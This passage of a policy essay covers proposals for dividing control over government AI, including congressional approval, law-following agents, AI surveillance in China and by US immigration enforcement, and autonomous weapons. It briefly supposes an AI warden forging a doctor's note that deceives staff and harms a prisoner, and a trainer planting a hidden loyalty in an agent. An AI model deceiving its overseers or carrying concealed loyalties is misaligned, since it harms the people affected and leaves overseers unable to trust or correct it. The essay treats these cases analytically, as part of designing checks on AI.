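Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for the police as well as the military. He sees a legitimate case for using them against a foreign invader but not against Americans. Breaches would be fairly easy to recognise, because an autonomous armed drone over Chicago would be illegal whatever its orders. But the drones built for foreign wars would still exist, under the command of the people the ban is meant to restrain, so the ban would need something like the off switch to back it up.

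Amodei would stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk for domestic surveillance and policing. He also proposes a new right for people whom the government acts against. If a tax agency used AI to search ten years of a shopkeeper's records and build a case against her, for example, she would have a right to use AI at least as capable as the agency's. He suggests basing this right on due process, the Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

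The right would help the shopkeeper only once the agency had acted against her. It would do nothing for someone whom the government watched for years but never charged. Even if her model were as capable as the agency's, the agency might run ten thousand copies while she could afford only one.

If the government blocked a model as too dangerous for the public, as Amodei's plan would allow, the proposal would also stop agencies from using that model in a case against a member of the public. Officials would probably dislike this restriction, but it may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because it would give them less reason to keep the best models for themselves.

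For companies, Amodei proposes mandatory testing by a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. He wants decisions to block a model to be protected from political favouritism, but his essay doesn't say how. He also wants AI companies to divide power internally, as Anthropic has tried to do with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. A body that a company creates for itself is a weaker check than one the law requires.

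### Ordinary policymaking instead of emergency orders

A power to block models is the kind of measure that Kapoor and Narayanan had warned against a month earlier, in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more of these features it has:

- it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before the harm has happened;
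- it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse;
- it bypasses normal lawmaking through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

By this test, the export controls that took Mythos offline in June were extraordinary in all three ways. Amodei's licensing scheme would be extraordinary in the first two ways but not the third, because Congress would have to create the scheme.

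Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, the main response was to make software more secure rather than to restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report weaknesses, tested their software automatically and got better at issuing fixes. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders gained a lot from them because they had deeper access than attackers to the systems being tested. For biological weapons, resilience means measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not an attacker has used AI.

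They also doubt that restricting models would work for long, because they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Licensing would therefore have to cover open models too and become stricter as the technology improved. They note that in the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later executive decisions rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

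Resilience could also reduce the demand for emergency powers, because a president has less reason to claim them if hospitals and power grids keep working after a cyberattack. But better-defended hospitals don't stop a government from searching its own citizens' records, so resilience can't replace Amodei's checks on the state.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that ordinary policymaking in the United States works poorly because veto points and procedures have accumulated for decades. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Yet veto points also limit what a president can do alone. Anyone who wants to divide control therefore has to decide which actions should need many people's agreement and which should need only a few people's.

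### Advice and consent

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring broad agreement before the executive branch uses advanced AI in the work most open to abuse. He models this on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate examines only the people at the top because it has no time to examine every clerk. But if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who led the department.

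The process would work like this:

1. Congress names "Protected Use Cases", the government functions that need extra oversight. O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. Congress bans AI from those functions unless a law specifically allows it. The Posse Comitatus Act treats the army's role in domestic policing in much the same way.
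3. Congress approves some uses in advance. These include narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilising, and the development and testing of more powerful ones.
4. An agency builds and tests a prototype with a generous budget from Congress, and briefs the relevant committees as it goes.
5. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal. It describes the system, its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes the agency may make.
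6. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and votes on it as an ordinary bill. The president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto.
7. Congress monitors the system. Officials who wilfully use AI without approval face civil and criminal penalties, and so do companies that wilfully help them.

O'Keefe gives an example of a system that might need such a vote. It combines data that agencies have bought, footage from public cameras, intelligence and information from mortgage applications. It then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. The government can lawfully hold all of this information, and the system would probably uncover thousands of real crimes. But a malicious government could use it to examine its opponents' lives and leave its allies alone, and defendants find it very hard to prove that a prosecution was selective. Congress could refuse to approve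 the system, or approve it only with safeguards against political targeting. Since the penalties would apply to every supplier, an agency couldn't avoid a refusal by switching companies.

Withdrawing an approval would be harder than refusing one. Congress would need to pass another law, which the president could veto, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. O'Keefe suggests sunset provisions, which end an approval on a fixed date, for particularly risky systems. There is a good case for including them in every approval, because the president would then have to win a new vote in Congress to keep the system running.

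Congress would also need to understand what it was voting on. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with its own experts and secure computers for classified systems. It would have separate majority and minority staff, so that each party had advisers it trusted. He doesn't want Congress to rely on the executive branch's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since the executive would be asking Congress for permission.

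### AI that refuses illegal orders

Congress can approve a system, but it can't read every order the system receives afterwards. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a safeguard within the system itself, by designing AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for but to refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when getting caught would hurt its boss more than the crime would help.

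An imaginary prison illustrates the danger. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight, and he loses his sight after the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold it. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner can't sue it because it isn't legally a person. The staff aren't liable because the AI deceived them, and in this example the state itself is immune, so the prisoner has nobody to sue.

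O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test AI agents before governments used them in sensitive roles, and exclude any that scored below a minimum. Congress might even require government AI agents to run on chips that block uncertified agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, says it builds on the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law.

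Older schemes of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. However, these exams don't test whether a model will obey the law.

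Obeying the law would also not prevent lawful abuses, and O'Keefe expects clever systems to be good at finding loopholes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents could learn to get round rules written to stop people from manipulating financial markets. These gaps are a large part of why O'Keefe argues that Congress should vote on each major system.

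### The trainer as a new guardian

Whoever trains a law-following agent has great influence over what it will refuse, so the trainer needs watching too. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the trainer would be applying rules that other people had made. They contrast this with developers who build in their own values, citing Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 declined to draw white couples but drew couples of other races. Laws, unlike a company's list of values, are passed by elected representatives and interpreted by independent judges, and courts have settled procedures for resolving disputes about what they mean.

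This is a good argument for using the law as the standard, but someone still has to decide how an AI agent will interpret it. Participants in the 2025 workshop pointed out that designers would have to choose whether the agent follows a statute's wording or its purpose. The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Justice Department. If those lawyers declared a surveillance programme legal, an agent trained to accept their opinions would run it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require the agent to refuse.

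An AI agent could instead predict what a court would decide, but many of the rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. Following judges also creates a new concentration of power, since one district judge might be able to change how every government AI agent in the country behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

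*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) counts certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among all four. An AI agent that can refuse a general's order does have a kind of power, but treating it as a separate actor could draw attention away from the people who control its training and could turn it against everybody else.

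The trainer's power would be less dangerous if other bodies controlled the rest of the process. A company could train the agent, an office of Congress could test it, judges could interpret the law, and an agency could give the daily orders. A trainer who planted a hidden loyalty would then have to get it past testers who worked for someone else, though they might still miss it.

Control over updates needs to be divided in the same way. An AI agent that passed its tests in January could take orders from someone else after an update in March. O'Keefe's approval bills would help, because they could list the changes an agency may make and forbid the rest.

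### How the designs compare

The table lists the failure that seems most likely for each design, though most of them could fail in several ways.

| Design | Whose power it limits | Who applies the check | What triggers it | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch for autonomous weapons | Military commanders | A court or legal review panel | Evidence of unlawful use | Speed: the attack is over before the judges act |
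| Ban on autonomous weapons at home | The armed forces and police | Courts, under a law from Congress | Any domestic use | Emergency powers: the president claims an exception |
| Equal AI for citizens | Government agencies | The person affected | Legal or regulatory action against that person | Secrecy: people can't contest surveillance they don't know about |
| Testing and blocking of models | AI companies | Outside testers and the government | A model trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Capture: officials favour friendly companies |
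| Advice and consent | The president and agencies | Congress | A plan to use AI in a protected function | Capture: party loyalty makes the vote a formality |
| Law-following AI | Anyone who gives the system orders | The system itself | An order it judges illegal | Capture: one group controls the training or the reading of the law |
| Resilience | Criminals and foreign attackers | Companies, hospitals and public agencies | An attack | Speed: the defences arrive too late |

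Secrecy could defeat almost any of these designs, because judges and senators can't object to a programme they don't know about. People inside the government have often revealed its abuses. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter cite the My Lai massacre, the torture at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They expect agencies to build AI systems that protect secrets, so officials might give the most controversial work to systems that would never leak it. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* makes a similar point about leaks and adds that AI may weaken the tensions between agencies that help to restrain a president on national security.

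AI systems are hard to understand even when outsiders can examine them, and national security classification keeps most outsiders from doing so. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" in her book of the same name, which Patel (2025) reviews in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*.

One possible remedy is to build government systems that automatically report certain uses to Congress. Another is to have a separate AI audit the records and tell overseers about violations without revealing secrets. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list both as questions for research. Either would need records that the agency couldn't edit first, because otherwise the agency could control what overseers see.

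### Delay and deadlock

The usual objection to dividing control is that it slows governments down, and a slow government may lose to a rival that acts without asking permission. O'Keefe and colleagues regard slower adoption of AI as perhaps the most significant objection to their own proposal. The state of Congress adds to this worry. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and less popular than ever, and that legislators have not checked the president as jealously as Madison hoped.

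Suppose, with invented numbers, that three bodies must all approve a system, and each independently approves 90% of good systems and 10% of abusive ones. Together they would approve only one abusive system in a thousand, but they would also block about 27% of the good ones (1 − 0.9^3). If a single party controlled all three and they always voted together, they would approve one abusive system in ten, the same as a single body.

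O'Keefe's plan reduces the risk of deadlock and delay by limiting what needs a vote. The uses he proposes putting to a vote are all domestic, so a deadlocked Congress wouldn't stop the armed forces from using AI against a foreign missile attack. Congress would also vote on a system before anyone used it, not on each of its actions, so an approved system could respond to an attack in seconds. He adds that there is precedent for Congress legislating in this much detail, since early Congresses fixed the exact number of troops and even their daily rations.

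These replies are weaker for threats that cross the border. A foreign government might attack through computers inside the United States, and the AI best able to trace the attack might be a domestic intelligence system still waiting for approval. New models may also arrive faster than Congress can approve the old ones. Allowing routine updates without another vote would help, but an agency would probably still need new approval to switch to a much more capable model.

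In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) offer a different answer to slowness by proposing that governments prepare before the crisis. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on government expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They also warn against writing detailed rules too early. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

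Their advice fits O'Keefe's research office well, since Congress could staff it long before the first vote. The flexible legal powers are harder to reconcile with divided control. A president could abuse any power flexible enough for an unforeseen emergency, so it matters who can declare the emergency and who can end it.

Divided control can also produce contradictory orders. A court might order a drone fleet to shut down during a battle while the president orders it to keep fighting. Amodei would give courts as well as commanders authority over the weapons, but he doesn't say whose orders should prevail. One solution would be to follow the shutdown order whenever the weapons are operating at home, but let commanders keep fighting a foreign enemy until a higher court has ruled. Mistaken shutdowns would then be most likely at home, where Amodei thinks the weapons shouldn't be used anyway.

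Emergencies remain the hardest case. O'Keefe's article includes no emergency procedure, and a president facing an attack would probably demand one. Congress could allow a protected use for, say, 14 days and require a vote to continue it. The law would also have to stop the president from declaring a new emergency on the fifteenth day, or the exception could last as long as he wanted.

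## Whether AI makes mass surveillance cheap and effective

Votes in Congress, court orders and independent tests all slow a government down, and the delay is worth accepting only if AI gives states surveillance abilities they used to lack. AI might make surveillance cheap without making it effective. It might also make surveillance good at frightening people but of little use for catching terrorists.

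### What the Stasi needed people for

Watching a whole population takes four steps. The state collects records, such as a phone's location or a remark an informer overheard. It then links each record to the right person and analyses the records to decide who deserves attention. Finally, it acts, perhaps by arresting someone or stopping them at a checkpoint.

The Stasi did nearly all of its surveillance with people. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, counts 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. That is one employee for every 180 people, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Including informers, one East German in 59 worked for the Stasi. At that ratio, a country of 300 million would need about 5.1 million employees and informers.

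The Stasi's methods included opening mail, eavesdropping and secretly breaking into flats, according to the BStU, the archive of Stasi files. Each method produced paper that somebody had to read. Staff also linked records by hand, through a central card file that covered six million people. Some files ran to more than a hundred volumes and others to a few pages, because even a secret police force this large had to choose whom to watch closely.

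The informers were a weak point as well as a strength, because people who inform out of belief can lose that belief. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports on a study that found the informers' main motive was political ideology.

### The price of reading everything

Language models could remove most of the labour from the analysis. Suppose a government wanted a model to read 10,000 words a day from each of 300 million people, including messages, emails and some conversations. That is 3 trillion words, or about 4 trillion tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge for text. At $0.07 per million tokens, a price some small commercial models had reached by late 2024, reading everything once would cost $280,000 a day.

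Human readers could never have done this. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could keep up with 12 people. The government would need 25 million readers, plus others to read what those readers wrote.

A better model would cost more, but the price would have to rise a long way before it protected anyone:

| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per person per year |
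|---|---|---|---|
| $0.07 | $280,000 | $102 million | $0.34 |
| $1 | $4 million | $1.5 billion | $4.87 |
| $10 | $40 million | $14.6 billion | $48.67 |

Even the cost in the last row is less than 2% of US defence spending. A government could also have the cheap model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to the expensive one, for a total of about $680,000 a day.

These figures leave out most of the system, though. The government must first collect the words, and end-to-end encryption would keep many of them out of its reach unless it hacked the phones. Speech also needs transcribing. If all 10,000 words were spoken, each person would produce a little over an hour of audio a day, or about 333 million hours in total. At ten cents an hour, transcription would cost $33 million a day, roughly 120 times as much as the reading.

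A model that read each day's words separately would also miss a plan discussed over several weeks. If it reread the previous 30 days every night, the lowest daily cost would rise to about $8.7 million. The estimate doesn't include storage, the reports the model writes, or the wages of anyone who acts on them. Bostrom's estimate for his surveillance tags was $140 per person per year, about 400 times the lowest figure in the table.

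Analysis has therefore become very cheap compared with the other parts of surveillance. A state can now afford to have all the records it already holds read, but it still has to pay for microphones, cameras or hackers to get records it doesn't have.

### Three million false alarms

Cheap AI surveillance helps the police only if it identifies the right people. Suppose 3,000 people in a population of 300 million are planning terrorist attacks, and the software detects 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 plotters and about 3 million innocent people. Because plotters are so rare, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

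Such a list would be almost useless for preventing an attack. If an investigator needed a day to check each name, 10,000 investigators would need 300 days.

More tests could shorten the list. If each extra test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the other tests' mistakes, about 9% of the remaining flags would be right after a second test and about 91% after a third. AI makes extra tests cheap, which is a serious objection to the view that false alarms make mass surveillance pointless.

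But the tests' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. A student writing a thesis about bombings might be wrongly flagged by every test for the same reason. Venkatasubramanian argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a prediction about someone's behaviour places her in a group whose members behave that way on average, so a system can be accurate about the group and still wrong about her.

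Finding rare plotters is also the hardest kind of search. The next table applies the same error rates to three searches, with illustrative numbers of people who fit each description.

| Whom the government wants | People who fit | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist plotters | 3,000 | 2,970 | 3.0 million | 0.1% |
| People without permission to live in the country | 12 million | 11.9 million | 2.9 million | 80% |
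| People who criticise the government in private | 30 million | 29.7 million | 2.7 million | 92% |

In the last row, the software is equally accurate but there are more people to find. Real error rates would differ between the searches, but criticism is probably easier to recognise in someone's messages than a plot they are trying to hide. The false alarms that make mass surveillance a poor tool against terrorism therefore give a political opposition much less protection.

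Intimidating people requires even less of the software. A person deciding whether to criticize the government cares how much doing so would raise her own risk. At these error rates, a critic has a 99% chance of being flagged, and someone who keeps quiet has a 1% chance. That difference is a strong reason to keep quiet, even if the police can't find any terrorists on their list.

Errors would weaken the threat if they became common enough. If a government flagged 60% of obedient people, obeying would do little to protect them. The government also has to punish some of the people it flags, or everyone will eventually notice that nothing happens to them.

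The Stasi relied on fear of this kind. Jedlitschka argues that the crucial element of power in East Germany was the myth that the Stasi was everywhere and could do anything. People didn't know what it knew, and the uncertainty kept most of them obedient. But in autumn 1989 hundreds of thousands of people marched. The Stasi could identify many of them from its files but couldn't use the files to disperse a crowd, and by January 1990 the government had to dissolve the agency.

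### The policing app in Xinjiang

China has used software to intimidate and detain people on a much larger scale in Xinjiang, home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines an app that connects officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), one of the region's main surveillance systems. The organisation obtained a copy of the app and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it.

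The IJOP gathers data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Officials add more through the app, including a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of her car, and the system links all of it to her national identity number. It then flags what it treats as irregular, such as:

- using a phone registered to someone else;
- using more electricity than normal;
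- leaving the area where she is registered without police permission.

The app's list of suspicious behaviours also includes not socialising with neighbours, often avoiding the front door, and using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. When someone is flagged, an official receives the alert and has to investigate. Human Rights Watch concludes that many, perhaps most, of these behaviours have no clear connection to terrorism.

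This required surprisingly little AI. Much of the system seems to work by simple rules, and the ones Human Rights Watch found needed nothing like today's models. One rule, for example, is to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. But the organization had no password for the app and couldn't see inside the central system, so more advanced analysis may have been going on there.

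The system also needed many people. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit residents regularly and gather information about them. That is one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, not counting the ordinary police, which is close to the Stasi's ratio of one for every 59 East Germans. The comparison is rough, because not all of these officials were full-time spies and they may not all have served at once. Still, the software seems to have created work as well as saved it. One official lamented that keeping up with the system had left his colleagues' eyes tired and red.

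The app monitors the officials too, recording their location when they submit information, scoring their performance and letting their superiors check on them. The wider crackdown also targets officials whom the authorities suspect of disloyalty. A ruler who needs 200,000 people to carry out orders would normally have to worry that some might quietly refuse, but here a refusal would show up as an unfinished task. Surveillance can therefore make staff less able to restrain a ruler even when it doesn't replace them.

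Credible estimates put the number of people in the region's "political education" camps at up to one million. It's hard to say how many were detained because of the software, since police, checkpoints and a political campaign also played a part. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) draws on a leaked list of detainees and concludes that the big-data programme arbitrarily selected Turkic Muslims for possible detention. Official documents state the principle that those who "ought to be taken, should be taken". A government that follows this rule has little reason to check whether the software flagged the right people, so false alarms hardly limit what it can do.

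The IJOP and some of the region's checkpoints automatically restrict people's movements according to how threatening the authorities consider them, forming what Human Rights Watch calls virtual fences. Some people can't leave their home area, and others can't enter public places. Stopping someone at a checkpoint takes far less labour than following them.

### Whether face recognition reduces unrest

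Xinjiang shows that a state can use software in severe repression, but it can't show how much difference the software made. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to measure this for face recognition across China. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those in which local police and other security agencies bought the technology.

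Police bought more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, purchases the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

That doesn't show that the unrest caused the purchases, because both might have come from something else, such as economic change. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because thunder or heavy rain affects whether people protest on a particular day but doesn't itself lead police to buy cameras. They took 18 weather measurements and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Using only the unrest that these combinations predicted, they found a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

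The researchers used the weather again to test whether the technology worked, since police buy it where they expect trouble and simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose police had already bought more face recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that these prefectures were calmer just because they were richer or more modern.

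This is the best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses unrest, but the reports of unrest come from news articles in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that the censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia. The study also doesn't show whether the police caught the organisers or people stayed at home because they were afraid. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

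The study also found that police forces hired fewer people after buying more face recognition, and that more of their staff worked in skilled desk jobs. Face recognition replaces someone who would have watched a screen, whereas the IJOP in Xinjiang kept officials busy by sending them to people's homes.

Companies that supplied tools for repression also benefited. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for private customers. Such contracts also tripled a company's likelihood of starting to export. If these effects hold, one government's purchases can improve the tools and make them easier for other governments to buy.

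All of this evidence is getting old. Human Rights Watch examined a version of the app from November 2017, and the unrest data end in 2020, before cheap language models existed. More recent surveys haven't filled the gap. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 preprint by Barez, Friend and colleagues, argues that AI moves surveillance from recording offences to anticipating them, but for Xinjiang it still relies on Human Rights Watch's work from 2019. It also lists "no human in the loop" among the features of modern surveillance, which fits poorly with a system that kept 200,000 officials at work.

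China's surveillance systems may be less integrated than people often assume. When someone in Xinjiang went "off-grid", the IJOP app let an official record that the person had left the region. Human Rights Watch infers that the IJOP may not have been linked to systems elsewhere in China, which would already have shown this. The June 2026 study *From Democracies to Autocracies* cautions that a surveillance system doesn't have to be centralised to be dangerous. When many bodies share a system, each can say that another is responsible for it.

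### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The newest detailed evidence comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports people in the country unlawfully. ICE has software for each of the four steps.

Palantir's ImmigrationOS combines Social Security files, tax data and number-plate readings to decide whom to deport first, according to *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026), a report by the campaign group No Tech for ICE. It also tracks people who leave the country without being deported. The contract promises "near real-time visibility" of migrants' movements, but that is weak evidence of what the software can do.

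A second Palantir tool, ELITE, uses generative AI for some of its analysis. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* describes how ELITE extracts addresses from records and warrants and puts possible targets on a map. Some of its data come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Each address has a "confidence score", and agents can use the map to find neighbourhoods where many targets seem to live. The score applies to the address, so it doesn't protect citizens living on the same street when agents arrive.

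Agents on the street can point a phone at someone's face and use an app called Mobile Fortify to look for a match. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion images of faces. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a million, a search of the whole collection would produce about 1,200 false matches. The app would presumably show only the best matches, but the best match could still be the wrong person. The news site 404 Media has documented one case in which the app misidentified someone, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

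ICE's surveillance technology costs very little by government standards. The American Immigration Council's *Mission Creep* lists $30 million for ImmigrationOS, $4.6 million for smartphones that scan irises and $3.75 million for face recognition from Clearview AI. No Tech for ICE puts Palantir's whole contract with the agency at up to $176.5 million. By comparison, Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in extra money in July 2025, including $45 billion for detention. Finding people has become cheap, but arresting and holding them still takes officers, vehicles and buildings.

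Federal agents have also used these tools on people whom ICE has no power to deport. Bloomberg News reports that agents have used face recognition while detaining American protesters. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* relays accounts from legal observers in Minnesota and Illinois, who said that agents had photographed them and their vehicles. A lawsuit in Maine alleges that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, used Mobile Fortify and other tools to intimidate people who were filming arrests. A court may reject these allegations. But being photographed by an agent may frighten people whether or not the app works, because they can't know which list they are now on.

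The Week's *ICE's facial scanning is the tip of the surveillance iceberg* reports that Customs and Border Protection, which also uses Mobile Fortify, says its monitoring is sufficient, while ICE says it is still developing its own. DHS had not released a policy on the app by June 2026, although members of Congress had asked for one. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* records that Customs and Border Protection also provided a face-recognition app for state and local police in November 2025.

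### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

American agencies can also buy records instead of collecting them. A weather or shopping app records where a phone goes, and the app's owner or an advertising company sells the data to a broker. The broker combines data from many apps and sells access to the government. The records may carry an advertising number instead of a name, but a phone that is at one house at night and one office during the day is usually easy to connect to a person.

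The Fourth Amendment would normally protect some of this information. In 2018, the Supreme Court decided in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the decision covers information they force a company to hand over, but not information that any customer can buy. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, but it generally doesn't cover data brokers. The government can therefore buy location records that it would otherwise need a warrant to get.

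AI makes these purchases much more useful. An agency's analysts once had to begin with a suspect because they couldn't go through a year of location data on a whole city. A model can search all of it and list the people who visited a mosque, a union office or a clinic. This is often lawful, so Anthropic's contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance would restrict more than the law does.

In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such records without a court order. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The purchases were still legal in February 2026, when Amodei noted that members of both parties opposed them and that the intelligence agencies acknowledged the privacy concerns.

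A ban on purchases would also leave agencies other ways to get data. Reason's *Facial Recognition* reports that ICE agents gained access to a nationwide database of number-plate readings from the company Flock Safety without a formal contract. The tax, Social Security and health records in ICE's systems came from information people gave the government to pay their taxes or get medical care, not from brokers. Keeping those records from immigration agents would take a separate law limiting what agencies may share with each other.

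## Whether autonomous weapons would remove the soldier who can refuse

A government that knows exactly who opposes it still needs soldiers or police to stop them when they march. If it could send obedient machines instead, the amount of protection people lost would depend on how often human forces refuse such orders, which can be checked against the historical record.

### Leipzig and Beijing

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi officers and members of a workers' militia. Three days earlier, a militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism with weapons if they had to. Many marchers feared a massacre, but nobody fired.

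No order to shoot seems to have reached the men on the streets that night, although people often remember the soldiers as having disobeyed one. Some militiamen had stayed at home, and their superiors doubted that the rest would fight. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local party, telephoned Egon Krenz, a member of the leadership in Berlin, who promised to call back. The crowd kept growing while Hackenberg waited, and he told his forces to act only in self-defence. Krenz approved the decision after the march had passed. Three other local party officials had already joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm.

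Leipzig is therefore better evidence of deterrence than of mutiny. If Hackenberg had commanded armed drones, he would still have had to decide whether to use them, but he wouldn't have had to wonder whether his men would shoot at their neighbours. He might still have held back for other reasons, such as his fear that Berlin would blame him for the deaths.

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989 and sent in troops, but crowds blocked the roads and argued with the soldiers, and the army pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The 38th went in anyway under other officers, and on the night of 3 June it was among the units that shot their way towards Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from the government's figure of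 about 200 civilians to several thousand.

Xu's refusal failed because the leadership could replace him and had two weeks to find people who would obey. It brought in troops from distant provinces, who were less likely to have relatives in the crowd. Suppose a ruler can call on ten units, and each has a 20% chance of obeying an order to fire, independently of the others. If one unit is enough, the ruler has an 89% chance of finding one that will obey (1 − 0.8^10). If the ruler needs all ten, the chance is about one in ten million. Refusal protects people best when a ruler needs most of the army immediately.

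Two cases can't show how often refusal works. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Some of that link probably runs the other way, because soldiers also abandon governments they expect to lose. Soldiers who disobey can also destroy a democracy, as Chile's did in 1973.

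Autonomous weapons would put more rulers in the position of the Chinese leadership in 1989. If one operator could direct 100 armed drones, 80 operators could replace the 8,000 men in Leipzig, and a ruler could search the whole country for 80 people willing to use the drones against a crowd. The operators could also work hundreds of miles away, so protesters could not talk to them as the people who surrounded the army's trucks in May 1989 could talk to the soldiers inside.

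### Drones in Ukraine and Libya

Today's weapons are far from that. Most attack drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. The weakness of piloted drones is their radio link, which the enemy can jam.

Some Ukrainian drones can therefore finish an attack after losing contact. The pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen, the software locks onto its image, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

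A person has chosen the target, so these drones aren't fully autonomous weapons. But the pilot can refuse only until the drone loses contact. If a child walks up to the truck after that, the pilot can't call off the attack.

The best-known claim that a drone chose its own targets concerns Libya. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that forces allied with the Libyan government had hunted retreating troops a year earlier with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. Newspapers described this as possibly the first time a robot had killed a person without human direction.

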